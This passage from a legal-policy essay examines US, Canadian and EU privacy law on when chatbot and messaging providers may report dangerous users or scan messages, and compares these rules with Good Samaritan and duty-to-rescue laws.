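OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 also had to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a privacy statute that restricts what American communications companies may disclose about their customers. OpenAI later invoked the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. If the Act covers chatbots, it prohibits some reports to the police and protects others, but it does not require a company to volunteer information.

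### What a company may disclose

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, prohibits both from knowingly divulging the contents of a customer's communications to anyone, with some exceptions. It also prohibits them from giving the government other customer records, such as a name or an address.

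Under subsection (b)(8), the emergency exception for contents, a company may disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that somebody could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency calls for "disclosure without delay". It may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. Subsection (c)(4) sets the same test for customer records.

The woman in Florida who wrote that she was about to shoot up a sheriff's office easily meets this test. A user who boasts of embezzling from an employer would not meet it, because nobody's life is in danger. The test is harder to apply to users like Van Rootselaar, who seem dangerous but have described no particular plan.

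A company unsure whether it faces an emergency may be able to use another exception, such as the one for disclosing contents with the user's consent. According to the House report on the 1986 bill, quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), people can consent by continuing to use a service whose published rules allow the disclosure. A chatbot company whose terms warn that it reports threats could argue that its users have consented in this way. A company may also disclose what it must to protect its own "rights or property". That might cover threats against Anthropic's headquarters, but it is less clear that employees' lives count as the company's rights or property.

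Another exception lets a company give the police messages that are evidence of a crime if it obtained them "inadvertently". A provider that runs classifiers to find dangerous users would struggle to argue that it found their messages inadvertently, so this exception favours companies that do not search for such users.

As worded, the emergency exception would not have let OpenAI send the conversations directly to the RCMP, because it covers only disclosures to governmental entities, which the Act defines as American federal, state or local bodies. The company could have gone to the FBI instead. It could also have given the RCMP the user's name and address, because the Act bans sharing customer records only with governmental entities. But it could not easily have explained why it was doing so, since "contents" include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message.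 By the same definition, Anthropic disclosed contents when it told the San Francisco police about a user's threats, even though it withheld the messages.

### How Congress loosened the test

The Act had no emergency exception for its first fifteen years. Congress added one in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), the original wording allowed a company to disclose the contents of communications to a law enforcement agency if it "reasonably" believed that an emergency involving "immediate danger" of death or serious injury required disclosure.

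In November 2002 Congress changed the required belief from a reasonable one to a good-faith one and deleted the word "immediate". It also let companies disclose to government bodies outside law enforcement. If a reviewer mistook the plot of a famous film for a real bank siege and called the police, the belief would be honest but probably not reasonable, so the company would have broken the law under the first version but would have a good defence under the second. Congress did not relax the test for customer records until March 2006, so for about three years a company needed a better reason to disclose a customer's name than to disclose the customer's messages.

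Since Congress deleted "immediate" in 2002, a chatbot company can use the exception when the disclosure is urgent, even if the attack is months away. A company that learned in June of a massacre planned for February could honestly believe that the police needed to know at once, because they would need time to find the weapons. OpenAI's test requires an "imminent" risk, which restores the condition Congress removed. OpenAI may have had good reasons for a stricter rule, but the Act did not require one.

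Since 2006, the attorney general has had to report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received voluntary emergency disclosures. The report must also summarise the basis for the disclosures where the department closed the investigation without criminal charges. These summaries could provide a rough count of false reports, but they leave out every disclosure to a sheriff or a city police department. An investigation can also end without charges when the danger was real, for example because the suspect died.

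### What a wrongful disclosure costs

Section 2707 lets a user sue a company that knowingly or intentionally violates the Act. A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses and any profits the company made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. For a wilful or intentional violation, the court may add punitive damages. A company that relied in good faith on a statutory authorisation, such as the emergency exception, has a complete defence. That defence also covers claims under "any other law", so it could defeat a state-law suit for invasion of privacy.

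The $1,000 minimum is far smaller than the $200,000 award in the earlier illustration, and the cost of defending a suit may matter more. In *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, a man sued Facebook and Yahoo for investigating his accounts and disclosing his private communications to federal agencies. The court paused the case in April 2021 until his criminal appeal was over and dismissed his complaint in March 2024. He filed a new complaint that May, so the companies were defending themselves again three years after the pause.

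Section 2702 does not penalize a company for staying silent. Its exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it, and Van Dort points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that no other American law requires companies to report credible, serious threats, though a separate statute does require them to report child sexual abuse material. In the terms of the earlier model, D is low when a company honestly believes there is an emergency and higher when it does not, while the Act adds nothing to S in either case. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose amending the Act to make clear that key exceptions permit disclosure without compelling it. The amendment would give users more privacy from the government, but it would also confirm that a company can safely stay silent.

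### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a prompt is a communication the law can protect, even though it is written to a computer. For more than twenty years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although no person is at the other end. They have also accepted search queries and information typed into web forms as contents of communications. It is hard to see why a question typed into a search engine would count but the same question typed to Claude would not. Pfefferkorn would protect the chatbot's replies as well.

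*Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) likewise counts AI prompts as contents. In later work that Pfefferkorn quotes, Pell and Salgado argue from the Act's legislative history that a communication does not have to involve a second person. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel on the question agreed that many chatbots are probably covered.

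Federal investigators may think so too. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied an old template. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies the wider 1986 law governs, but Pell and Salgado also wrote that article, so it is not independent support.

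The argument that the law doesn't cover a company depends on what else the company does with the messages. The law bars remote computing services from disclosing data only if they hold it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and have no authority to access it to provide any other kind of service. An electronic communication service has to protect only messages in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to the recipient or backup storage.

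In the *Snap* case, prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother. His lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of the brother's messages, hoping to show that the brother was violent. The companies refused, citing the Act, but in July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled against them. It held that the Act did not cover the messages because both companies' terms let them use customers' content for their own business purposes, such as improving their products. The court ordered the companies to give the messages to the trial judge, who would decide what Pina's lawyers could see. It added that companies in this position "can voluntarily disclose wrongdoing to authorities".

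Snap argued that the word "solely" matters only when users have not authorised the company to access their messages for other purposes, and that its own users had. The court thought this made little sense, because people who have let a company use their messages for its own purposes have less privacy to protect. It also conceded that the clause was hardly "a model of clarity".

Pell and Salgado object that the definition of electronic storage does not make backup the only permissible purpose. Two federal appeals courts had already held that messages kept so that the user can read them again count as backup. Pell and Salgado also regard scanning for security risks, and even choosing advertisements, as processing. They warn that, on the California court's reading, an email company that scanned for malware or child abuse images would lose the Act's protection for everything it scanned. Salgado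 has consulted for Meta on the Act, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. The court's reading also has an awkward consequence for chatbots, since a company that monitored its users for threats could become free to report them, while one that never looked would remain bound by the ban.

The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision in September 2024, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025. The appellate law firm GMSR listed no ruling as of July 2026. EFF, a digital rights group, has urged the court to reverse the decision, arguing that companies could otherwise voluntarily pass the contents of users' messages to other corporations. Oregon's Supreme Court has heard a similar dispute over a defendant's subpoena to Meta. The defence argued that prosecutors could get the same records "with relative ease", Courthouse News reports.

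Neither case concerns a chatbot. Judge Corley's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs does, but it rested on OpenAI's failure to show that the Act applied, so another company could still make a better argument that it does. If the California court's reasoning stands, it may apply more strongly to chatbots than to Snapchat, since a company that trains its next model on customers' conversations is plainly using them for its own business. Corporate customers' contracts often forbid such training, so their messages might stay protected. A provider's freedom to report a threat could then depend on which subscription the user had bought.

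### What coverage does to incentives

Coverage makes some reports safer and others more dangerous.

| Provider's choice | If the Act covers the chatbot | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it honestly believes is an emergency | Lawful, with a complete defence that extends to other laws | The user may sue under state privacy law or the provider's terms |
| Reports a worrying user without believing there is an emergency | Unlawful unless another exception applies; at least $1,000 plus legal fees if the user wins | The user may sue under state privacy law or the provider's terms |
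| Says nothing | No penalty under the Act | No penalty under the Act |

A provider that is confident it faces an emergency should therefore want the Act to apply, while one that is unsure should want to fall outside it, because it could then report without first deciding whether the danger was urgent enough. Users have more reason to worry when the Act does not apply, because their main protection would then be the company's own terms and an uneven mix of other laws.

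Coverage under the Act could also limit liability for failing to disclose, since a court can hardly find a company negligent for withholding what a federal statute forbids it to disclose. If the Act covers ChatGPT and nobody at OpenAI believed there was an emergency in June 2025, the company could argue that it could not lawfully give the police the conversations. The plaintiffs could answer that the user had consented through OpenAI's published policy, or that the reviewers who wanted to call the police did believe there was an emergency. If the Act does not apply, OpenAI loses this defence. In either case, it could have blocked the second account, since the Act restricts disclosure, not other forms of intervention.

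### Kelsey Smith and the duty to answer

In June 2007 a man abducted Kelsey Smith, who was 18, from a shop's car park in Overland Park, Kansas. Police asked Verizon, her mobile carrier, to locate her phone. The emergency exception for customer records already let Verizon disclose the location if it believed in good faith that she was in danger, but the company took about four days to do so. Searchers then found her body within an hour. Her killer had probably murdered her on the first evening, so a faster answer might not have saved her, but Verizon could not have known that at the time.

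Her parents campaigned for a law that would force carriers to respond, and Kansas passed one in 2009. More than twenty other states have followed. Under the Kansas law, a carrier must give police a phone's location when they request it in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious physical harm. Nobody can sue the carrier for complying in good faith. Kansas combined a duty with immunity, which produces the lowest reporting threshold in the earlier model.

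The risk of too many reports is smaller here, however, because the carrier does not have to look for danger or judge how serious it is. Its duty begins when the police ask, usually after a frightened family has contacted them. A phone's location also reveals much less than months of chatbot conversations. A similar law for AI providers would help the police once they had a suspect or a missing person, but it would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's conversations and the RCMP had no reason to ask for them.

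### Forged emergency requests

A company that has to answer in minutes has little time to check who is asking. Criminals have exploited this by sending fraudulent emergency data requests from hacked police email accounts or with forged official documents. Bloomberg News reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had responded to forged requests in 2021 by giving hackers customers' home addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In November 2024 the FBI warned American companies that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send more of these requests.

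The Act gives the victims little help. Its ban on sharing customer records covers only disclosures to governmental entities, which do not include hackers. A company may therefore have complied with section 2702 if it gave a customer's home address to a stalker, but it has probably violated the section if it gave the address to a real detective without legal process or an emergency. The ban on disclosing the contents of messages applies whoever receives them. A company that sent messages to an impostor would probably need the good-faith defence, because the emergency exception covers only disclosures to genuine government bodies.

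Companies grant most of the emergency requests they receive. Meta received about 21,700 worldwide in the first half of 2021 and provided some data in 77% of cases. Apple received 1,162 in the second half of 2020 and provided data in 93%. If 1% of Meta's requests had been forged and Meta had granted them at its usual rate, it would have given data to impostors about 167 times in six months. Refusing more requests would protect some customers from impostors but leave the police waiting in real emergencies, as they waited for Verizon.

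These figures count police requests, so they do not measure how often companies volunteer information. Voluntary reports are also much less open to this kind of fraud, because a provider that calls the police can look up the number itself. A law requiring AI providers to answer emergency requests would expose them to forged requests in a way that a law requiring them to report threats would not.

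### Canada's permissive rule

The emergency exception in Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, section 7(3)(e) of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Disclosure is optional, as in the United States, and Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by keeping quiet.

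The Canadian exception lets a provider disclose information to anyone who needs it, including a school or an intended victim, whereas the American emergency exception covers only disclosures to government. But an organisation that uses the Canadian exception must tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. This is a sensible safeguard when a hospital shares a patient's records, but a company that reports a suspected gunman would have to alert him that the police might be on their way.

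Another PIPEDA exception, section 7(3)(d), may suit such cases better. It lets an organisation volunteer information to a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one that somebody is about to commit. It does not require an emergency, but "reasonable grounds" is a stricter standard than the American good-faith belief. A reviewer who honestly but unreasonably mistook a novelist's plot for a real plan would not meet the Canadian standard.

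## Europe's lapse in permission to scan messages

Privacy law in the United States and Canada lets companies disclose some alarming messages, but it is hard to tell how many reports that permission produces. The European Union has twice let a similar permission lapse and then restored it, so we can compare what companies did with and without it. The permission allowed companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for adults trying to groom children. During the first lapse, which began in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning and reports from EU countries fell by more than half. During the second, from April to July 2026, Facebook's owner and three other large companies kept scanning anyway, and reports to the German police hardly changed.

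### How the permission disappeared

Meister (2026) explains in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 bans companies from monitoring messages without users' consent. For years the directive did not apply to messaging apps or webmail. Those services only had to comply with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and several of them scanned for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

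On 21 December 2020 a new telecoms code extended the directive to messaging, webmail and internet calls, so that their users would have the same privacy as users of other communications services. The directive has no exception for finding CSAM, so the change removed the clear legal basis for scanning. National parliaments could have passed their own exceptions, but not all did.

In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary derogation (exemption) from the directive's confidentiality rules for companies that scanned for CSAM or grooming and met certain conditions. It took effect that August and did not require any company to scan. Lawmakers intended to replace it with a permanent law, but they had not agreed on one by 2024, so they extended the derogation to 3 April 2026.

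Child-safety organisations disagree on whether the law allows companies to scan messages without a derogation. NCMEC, the American clearing house to which US companies must report any CSAM they find, treats scanning as prohibited in its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets such images taken down, writes in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that detection "is not explicitly prohibited" but is legally uncertain. The recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) support NCMEC's reading. They state that without a derogation or a national exception, companies "can no longer rely on" the GDPR to scan messages. But recitals do not bind courts as a law's articles do, so a company could still argue that scanning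 is legal.

### The first lapse

Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU in December 2020, saying the new rules left it no choice. Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and the social app Yubo kept scanning under the same rules, saying this was the responsible course. Facebook's decision affected the number of reports far more than theirs did, because Facebook filed over 90% of the reports NCMEC received worldwide in 2020.

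NCMEC counted about 58% fewer reports for EU countries from December 2020 until the derogation. IWF gives the same percentage for the first 18 weeks, which ended in late April 2021, more than three months before the derogation took effect. Neither organisation states the baseline, and using the preceding weeks could give a different figure from using the same weeks a year earlier, since reports can fluctuate a good deal from month to month. Still, random variation is unlikely to explain so large a fall, especially one that began when the biggest source of reports stopped scanning.

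The figure probably understates how much detection in private messages fell. The directive did not stop companies from scanning public posts, and NCMEC's total includes reports about those posts. If a quarter of the earlier reports had come from public posts and the number of such reports had held steady, reports about private messages would have fallen by 77%.

None of this shows that abuse fell. IWF says that a fall in reports means "less abuse is detected", but that does not necessarily follow, because many reports are of no use to the police. Figures from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, allow a rough check. In 2024 NCMEC sent the German federal police, the BKA, 205,728 reports, of which 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law. If a random 58% of the reports had been cut, the police would have lost about 62,000 relevant ones. Even if every irrelevant report had been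 cut first, they would still have lost about 20,000 relevant ones. The 2020 fall could have left the number of relevant reports unchanged only if at least 58% of the earlier reports were irrelevant, compared with 48% in Germany in 2024.

Even a relevant report may do little to protect a child. Companies find much of the material by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images that specialists have already verified. A match can reveal an offender, but the police may have identified the child in the picture years ago. The suspect may also be a child. Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child-abuse commissioner note that young offenders have often filmed themselves and that many forward images to friends without realising it could be a crime (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

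Reports can also fall because companies can scan fewer messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company cannot scan it on its servers. The spread of encryption could explain a gradual decline, but it would hardly have halved reports in a few weeks.

### The second lapse

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the derogation by two years. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed, but Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a restricted version on 11 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down five days later. Parliament's final vote on 26 March confirmed that the derogation would expire on 3 April.

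The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, predicted a drastic fall in reports, and Europol's director expressed grave concern, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* recounts. Their warnings made sense if companies were going to stop scanning, as Facebook had in 2020.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning after the derogation expired, and accused the EU of an "irresponsible failure", according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. For Meta, which owns Facebook, this reversed its 2020 position. TikTok had joined the four in March in calling for new legislation. It did not sign the April statement, but that does not prove it stopped scanning.

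According to Meister, the companies relied on their terms of service and on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Both arguments look weak. The directive requires the consent of the users concerned, and a court might well doubt that accepting a long contract amounts to consenting to scans of private messages. The Digital Services Act can make platforms liable for illegal content they fail to remove, but that does not obviously entitle them to search private messages for it. Lawyers called the companies' legal position a "gray area", and Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning for child abuse* that the four companies faced a growing risk of legal challenges.

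The fall in reports that the police had predicted did not happen, at least in Germany. Meister obtained the BKA's monthly figures, which show that NCMEC still sent it more than 10,000 reports a month after the lapse. The number fell slightly, but the BKA said the number regularly fluctuates and it had found no concrete link between the fall and the change in the law. Meister also gives a figure of more than 500 reports a day, compared with an average of 562 in 2024, so by that measure the fall was at most 11%.

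These figures cover one country and less than three months. Small companies may have stopped scanning without noticeably lowering the total, because large companies file most of the reports. Meta also had less to lose by stopping than in 2020, because it had begun to encrypt Messenger chats by default in late 2023. Even so, the legal change was much the same in both lapses, and reports collapsed only when the company that filed most of them stopped scanning.

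Meister concludes that voluntary scanning needs no special law. The German figures support a narrower claim, that reports can continue for a few months without one if the largest companies are willing to take a legal risk. Facebook was not willing in 2020, and a company without a large legal department might not be willing now.

### The new derogation

Parliament voted again on 9 July 2026. At second reading, it needed 360 votes, an absolute majority of its members, to reject or amend the Council's text, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains. Parliament had earlier wanted judicial review of scanning but now accepted that this would be hard to impose, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. It insisted only on excluding messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or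 will be applied". The Council accepted the amendment on 23 July. The new derogation, which runs until 3 April 2028, took effect on 31 July, 17 weeks after the old one expired.

France voted for the text so reports could resume on a firm legal basis, but it called the wording on encryption "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The words "will be" seem to rule out checking a picture on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it, which IWF recommends. The Council has said it may take a different position on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The Commission proposed that law in May 2022, and negotiations were still under way when the new derogation passed.

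Before a company may rely on the derogation, it must normally assess the effects of its scanning tools on privacy and consult a data protection authority. A company that was already scanning has eight months to finish the consultation if it starts within a month. Companies that kept scanning through the lapse can therefore continue. But because the derogation took effect only on 31 July, users might still be able to sue over messages that companies scanned during the 17-week lapse.

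### Whether companies should scan at all

Scanning is voluntary for the company but not for its users, and this is the core of the privacy objection. To find a few criminals, a company searches the messages of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Even the European Parliament and Council of the EU accept that voluntary scanning interferes with the fundamental rights of every user. Critics add that many of the resulting reports are useless. Donata Vogtschmidt, a left-wing member of the German parliament, told Meister that nearly half of those reaching the BKA are false and that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. (A report that is irrelevant under German law may still have been correct under American law, so "false" is probably too strong for some of them.)

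IWF replies that the tools look only for signs of abuse, and that no person sees a message unless a tool flags it. It adds that victims have a right to privacy, which offenders violate again each time they share an image.

The reply is strongest for hash matching, because a tool that checks fingerprints against a list of verified images reveals almost nothing about anyone else's photographs. But the derogation also covers classifiers, which estimate whether a new image shows abuse or whether an adult's messages to a child amount to grooming. Classifiers assess unverified material, so they will make more mistakes. IWF itself argues that they are becoming more important, because generative AI produces images that appear on no list. If so, hash matching, the least intrusive kind of scanning, will gradually catch a smaller share of the material.

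The derogation's conditions partly address this. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Tools that scan text may detect only suspicious patterns and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. Companies must also publish their error rates every year and give users a way to complain. These are sensible limits on wrongful reports, but they do not address objections to the search itself.

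### Why the companies diverged

Facebook and Microsoft faced the same directive in December 2020 and made opposite choices. They may have had different lawyers or different consciences, but neither is necessary to explain the split. Suppose that scanning is worth R to a company, counting its reputation, its conscience and any liability that it avoids. Let q be the probability that a court or regulator finds the scanning unlawful, and F the loss to the company if that happens. The company will scan if R > qF, or

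q < R / F.

If R is $10 million and F is $100 million, the company will tolerate a 10% chance of losing. If F is $1 billion, it will tolerate only 1%. If its lawyers put the chance at 5%, it would keep scanning in the first case and stop in the second. These numbers are invented, but Facebook's F was probably unusually high in 2020, because it ran some of Europe's largest messaging services and privacy campaigners and regulators were already pursuing it.

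By 2026 companies had stronger reasons to keep scanning. The Digital Services Act had made illegal content a greater concern for platforms, and campaigners had spent years citing the 58% fall, so any company that stopped could expect bad publicity. The four that continued announced it together, which made it harder for a regulator to single one out. They could also expect some sympathy because four European commissioners had publicly blamed Parliament for the lapse, although most enforcement of privacy law falls to national authorities.

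In the earlier reporting model, immunity achieved nothing without a duty, but permission did matter in the first lapse. Facebook had chosen to scan messages for years, though no EU law required it to, and stopped when the legal basis disappeared. A permissive exception can therefore prevent omissions by companies that already want to act, but it has much less effect on companies that would rather not scan.

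During the first lapse, legal doubt led the company that filed most of the reports to stop scanning. At least five others continued to scan in 2020, so a legislator who only counted companies might have concluded that the doubt was nearly harmless.

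## Good Samaritan laws for bystanders

Bystanders face a simpler version of the provider's choice, and lawmakers have tried to influence it with three kinds of law, all often called "Good Samaritan laws". American states give immunity to people who provide emergency aid. Nearly all of them also protect people who call for help at a drug overdose from some drug charges. The third kind, a duty to rescue, makes it an offence to refuse an easy rescue. Vermont, Minnesota, Rhode Island and several European countries have such a duty, and it is the only one of the three that penalises a failure to act.

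### Immunity for emergency aid

A typical emergency-aid law protects a volunteer who helps in good faith from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from reasonable care. It would protect a passer-by who cracks a rib during chest compressions, but probably not one who attempts surgery with a penknife.

States differ in whom they protect. According to AARP's *Don't Be Afraid to Be a Good Guy in These States*, Virginia, Pennsylvania and Delaware cover anyone who gives emergency help, while Alabama covers only trained rescuers and public education employees, except during cardiac arrest. The laws generally exclude people who already had a duty to act. *Good Samaritan Laws*, an article for clinicians, explains that immunity would give no further incentive to someone the law already requires to help.

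The conditions attached to an immunity can make it nearly worthless. According to *Drug Misuse* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, by 2020 every state and the District of Columbia gave civil immunity to at least some people who administer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. North Dakota withholds immunity for recklessness, gross negligence or intentional misconduct, so a helper who was merely careless is still protected. Hawaii requires reasonable care, which adds little protection because a helper who took reasonable care was not negligent and should have won the lawsuit anyway. South Dakota lets friends and relatives carry naloxone but protects only first responders if using it causes an injury.

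### Immunity for calling about an overdose

Someone whose friend stops breathing after injecting heroin has a much better reason to be afraid, because the police may arrive with the ambulance. New Mexico passed the first law to address this in 2007. GAO found that by 2020, 47 states and the District of Columbia had such a law.

All but one of these 48 laws give the caller immunity from some criminal charges. The exception, Utah's, offers only a defence at trial and the chance of a lighter sentence. Forty-four cover drug possession but not supply. Alabama protects callers only from misdemeanour charges, such as possessing marijuana for personal use, while Illinois includes possession of less than 3 grams of heroin. Iowa, South Carolina and Vermont also protect some people who supplied drugs, and Vermont's immunity extends to every drug offence.

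Forty-one laws prevent an arrest or a charge. Under another six, the police can arrest the caller and prosecutors can bring charges, which a court must dismiss before trial. Those six laws protect the caller from a conviction, but they don't help someone who mainly fears a night in a cell.

Many laws add conditions. In Minnesota, the caller must be the first to seek help, give their name, stay at the scene and cooperate with the authorities. Iowa protects a person only once. Ohio protects a person up to twice, may require a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days, and excludes anyone on probation or parole, according to *It's a last straw situation*, a study of drug users in rural Ohio. People on probation have an especially strong reason not to call, since a minor drug offence could send them to prison. Yet only 25 of the laws that GAO reviewed protect a caller's probation or parole.

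### Duties to rescue

Vermont's law requires anyone who knows that another person is "exposed to grave physical harm" to give reasonable assistance. The maximum penalty is a $100 fine. Melkevik (2018), in *Against Samaritan Laws*, calls the Vermont and Minnesota statutes "toothless" compared with the laws of civil-law countries, where people who fail to help can go to jail.

Germany is one of those countries. Section 323c of its criminal code, which Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reproduces, punishes failing to help in an accident or other emergency with up to a year in prison. It applies to people when their help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, in particular when they could give it without considerable danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties.

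Rhode Island has a similar duty for people at the scene of an emergency, but only if they can help without endangering themselves or others. Anyone at the scene of a murder, manslaughter, sexual assault or armed robbery who knows that another person is the victim must also tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes*, a table of American laws, gives the penalty as up to six months in jail or a fine of $500 to $1,000.

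### How often bystanders fail to help

For *Rescue Without Law* (2006), the law professor David Hyman spent more than four years looking for cases in which Americans helped or failed to help a stranger. He took failures mainly from the media, and rescues from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about twenty other organisations that give awards for heroism. The University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* reports that he found an average of 1.7 failures a year, 263 rescues that put the rescuer at risk and 1,003 that did not. That is about 740 rescues for every failure.

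The true ratio could be very different because neither source is complete. Most people who give first aid win no medal, and people who watch a stranger drown without helping seldom tell a newspaper. In *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, Hyman says he measured the "provable frequency" of rescue and non-rescue, which is about as much as the data can support.

Hyman also asked whether states with a duty to rescue differ from those without one. Known failures to rescue are too rare to show whether they differ on that measure. The three states with a duty, Vermont, Minnesota and Rhode Island, have just over 2% of the American population, so at the national rate they would have about one known failure every 25 years. Even a law that prevented every failure would barely change the data.

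About 100 Americans die each year trying to save someone else, six times as many as died from known failures to rescue in an entire decade. Hyman gives the example of Charles Schulze, a 73-year-old lawyer who pulled two boys from the sea in Florida and collapsed as he reached the shore. These deaths are a good argument for teaching people how to rescue safely, but a weaker one against a duty to rescue, because the statutes do not require dangerous rescues. However, a frightened bystander may not remember that exemption.

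The count also suggests that emergency-aid immunity changes little. People who will risk drowning for a stranger are unlikely to stop because the stranger might sue. Fear of a lawsuit may matter more to someone who only needs to give first aid. Many immunity laws are more than fifty years old, but hardly anyone has measured whether they increase rescues.

### Whether overdose immunity saves lives

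The evidence on overdose immunity is better, because states adopted it at different times and death certificates record the outcome. GAO found four studies that compared death rates across states. Three covered the whole country and compared the change in states that passed a law with the change in states that had not. One of these estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 15%, which was just statistically significant. The other two estimated reductions of 14% and between 11% and 14%, but neither result was significant. The fourth study covered five Midwestern states and found falls of 1% to 16%, of which only the one in Illinois was significant.

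GAO thinks the consistent direction of these results suggests a real effect. But all four studies used the same federal data on deaths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. States were also adopting other drug policies at the time, including wider access to naloxone, and a study that does not fully separate these policies may attribute the effects of one law to another.

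*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found the opposite, with about 404 more overdose deaths per 300 million people after states adopted overdose immunity. It found an even larger increase after states widened access to naloxone, including more deaths involving cocaine. Naloxone has no effect on cocaine, so it is hard to see how a naloxone law could cause those deaths. The increases may instead reflect the spread of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that dealers were mixing into other drugs, and legislators' tendency to act where deaths were already rising. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which surveys the wider research, describes the effects on deaths as mixed.

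If immunity saves lives, it should do so by leading more people to call for emergency help. None of the studies GAO reviewed compared the overall rate of emergency calls in one place before and after a law. One study came close. It compared New York, which had passed a law, with New Jersey, which had not, and found that emergency visits and hospital admissions for accidental opioid overdoses rose in New York. *Assessing the impact of the Good Samaritan Law*, a computer simulation of Connecticut, suggests that the state's law has led to more calls but has not yet affected deaths.

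The law can reassure frightened people only if they know about it. GAO found seven studies of people likely to witness an overdose, such as drug users and people who had asked for naloxone. The share who knew about their state's law ranged from 15% to 77%. In two surveys, those who knew were significantly more likely to call for help. But some of them may have learned about the law in training that also taught them to call, so the training may explain part of the difference.

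A 15% fall in deaths looks rather large given these figures. Suppose that half of all overdose deaths involve a witness who is too frightened to call, and that 40% of those witnesses know the law. The law can then affect at most 20% of deaths. For deaths to fall by 15%, three quarters of the witnesses who know the law would have to call because of it, and each call would have to save a life.

The police do not always know the law either, so a caller may have to rely on an officer who has never heard of the immunity. In one study, fewer than a quarter of officers had heard of their state's law more than a year after it passed. In another, covering 20 states, 91% had heard of it, but many could not say exactly whom it protected or from what. Training can fix this, since nearly all the officers in a third study answered correctly after a course. Even a well-trained officer in Georgia, though,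 has to determine whether the powder a person is carrying weighs less than four grams.

March (2026), in *Good Samaritan Laws and Illicit Drug Crime*, found that drug-sale offences fell significantly in four of five categories after states adopted these laws. Critics had worried that immunity would let drug dealers operate more freely. NDSU's *Good Samaritan Laws May Save Lives and Reduce Drug Crime* explains that more emergency calls bring more police to places where dealers work.

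Overdose immunity probably has more effect than emergency-aid immunity because it removes a danger that callers actually fear. It also helps that many callers are the victim's friends and already want to call. As with scanning in Europe, legal protection matters most to people who want to act but are afraid to.

### Landes and Posner on liability for failing to rescue

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1978 that a duty to rescue could leave victims worse off. Grush (1998), in *The Inefficiency of the No-Duty-to-Rescue Rule*, explains their reasoning with the example of Beth, a strong swimmer whose favourite beach is popular with tourists who swim badly. If the law makes her liable for failing to save them, she may give up that beach for a quieter one where everyone swims well. The tourists would then lose a rescuer who might have saved them voluntarily.

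Landes and Posner also suggested that a duty would weaken a rescuer's motives, because people would see the rescuer as obeying the law rather than as a hero. Harel and Jacob (2002), in *An Economic Rationale for the Legal Treatment of Omissions in Tort Law*, call this a "dubious psychological conjecture". They also doubt that a duty would make Beth change beaches, since serious proposals require only easy rescues that burden the rescuer little.

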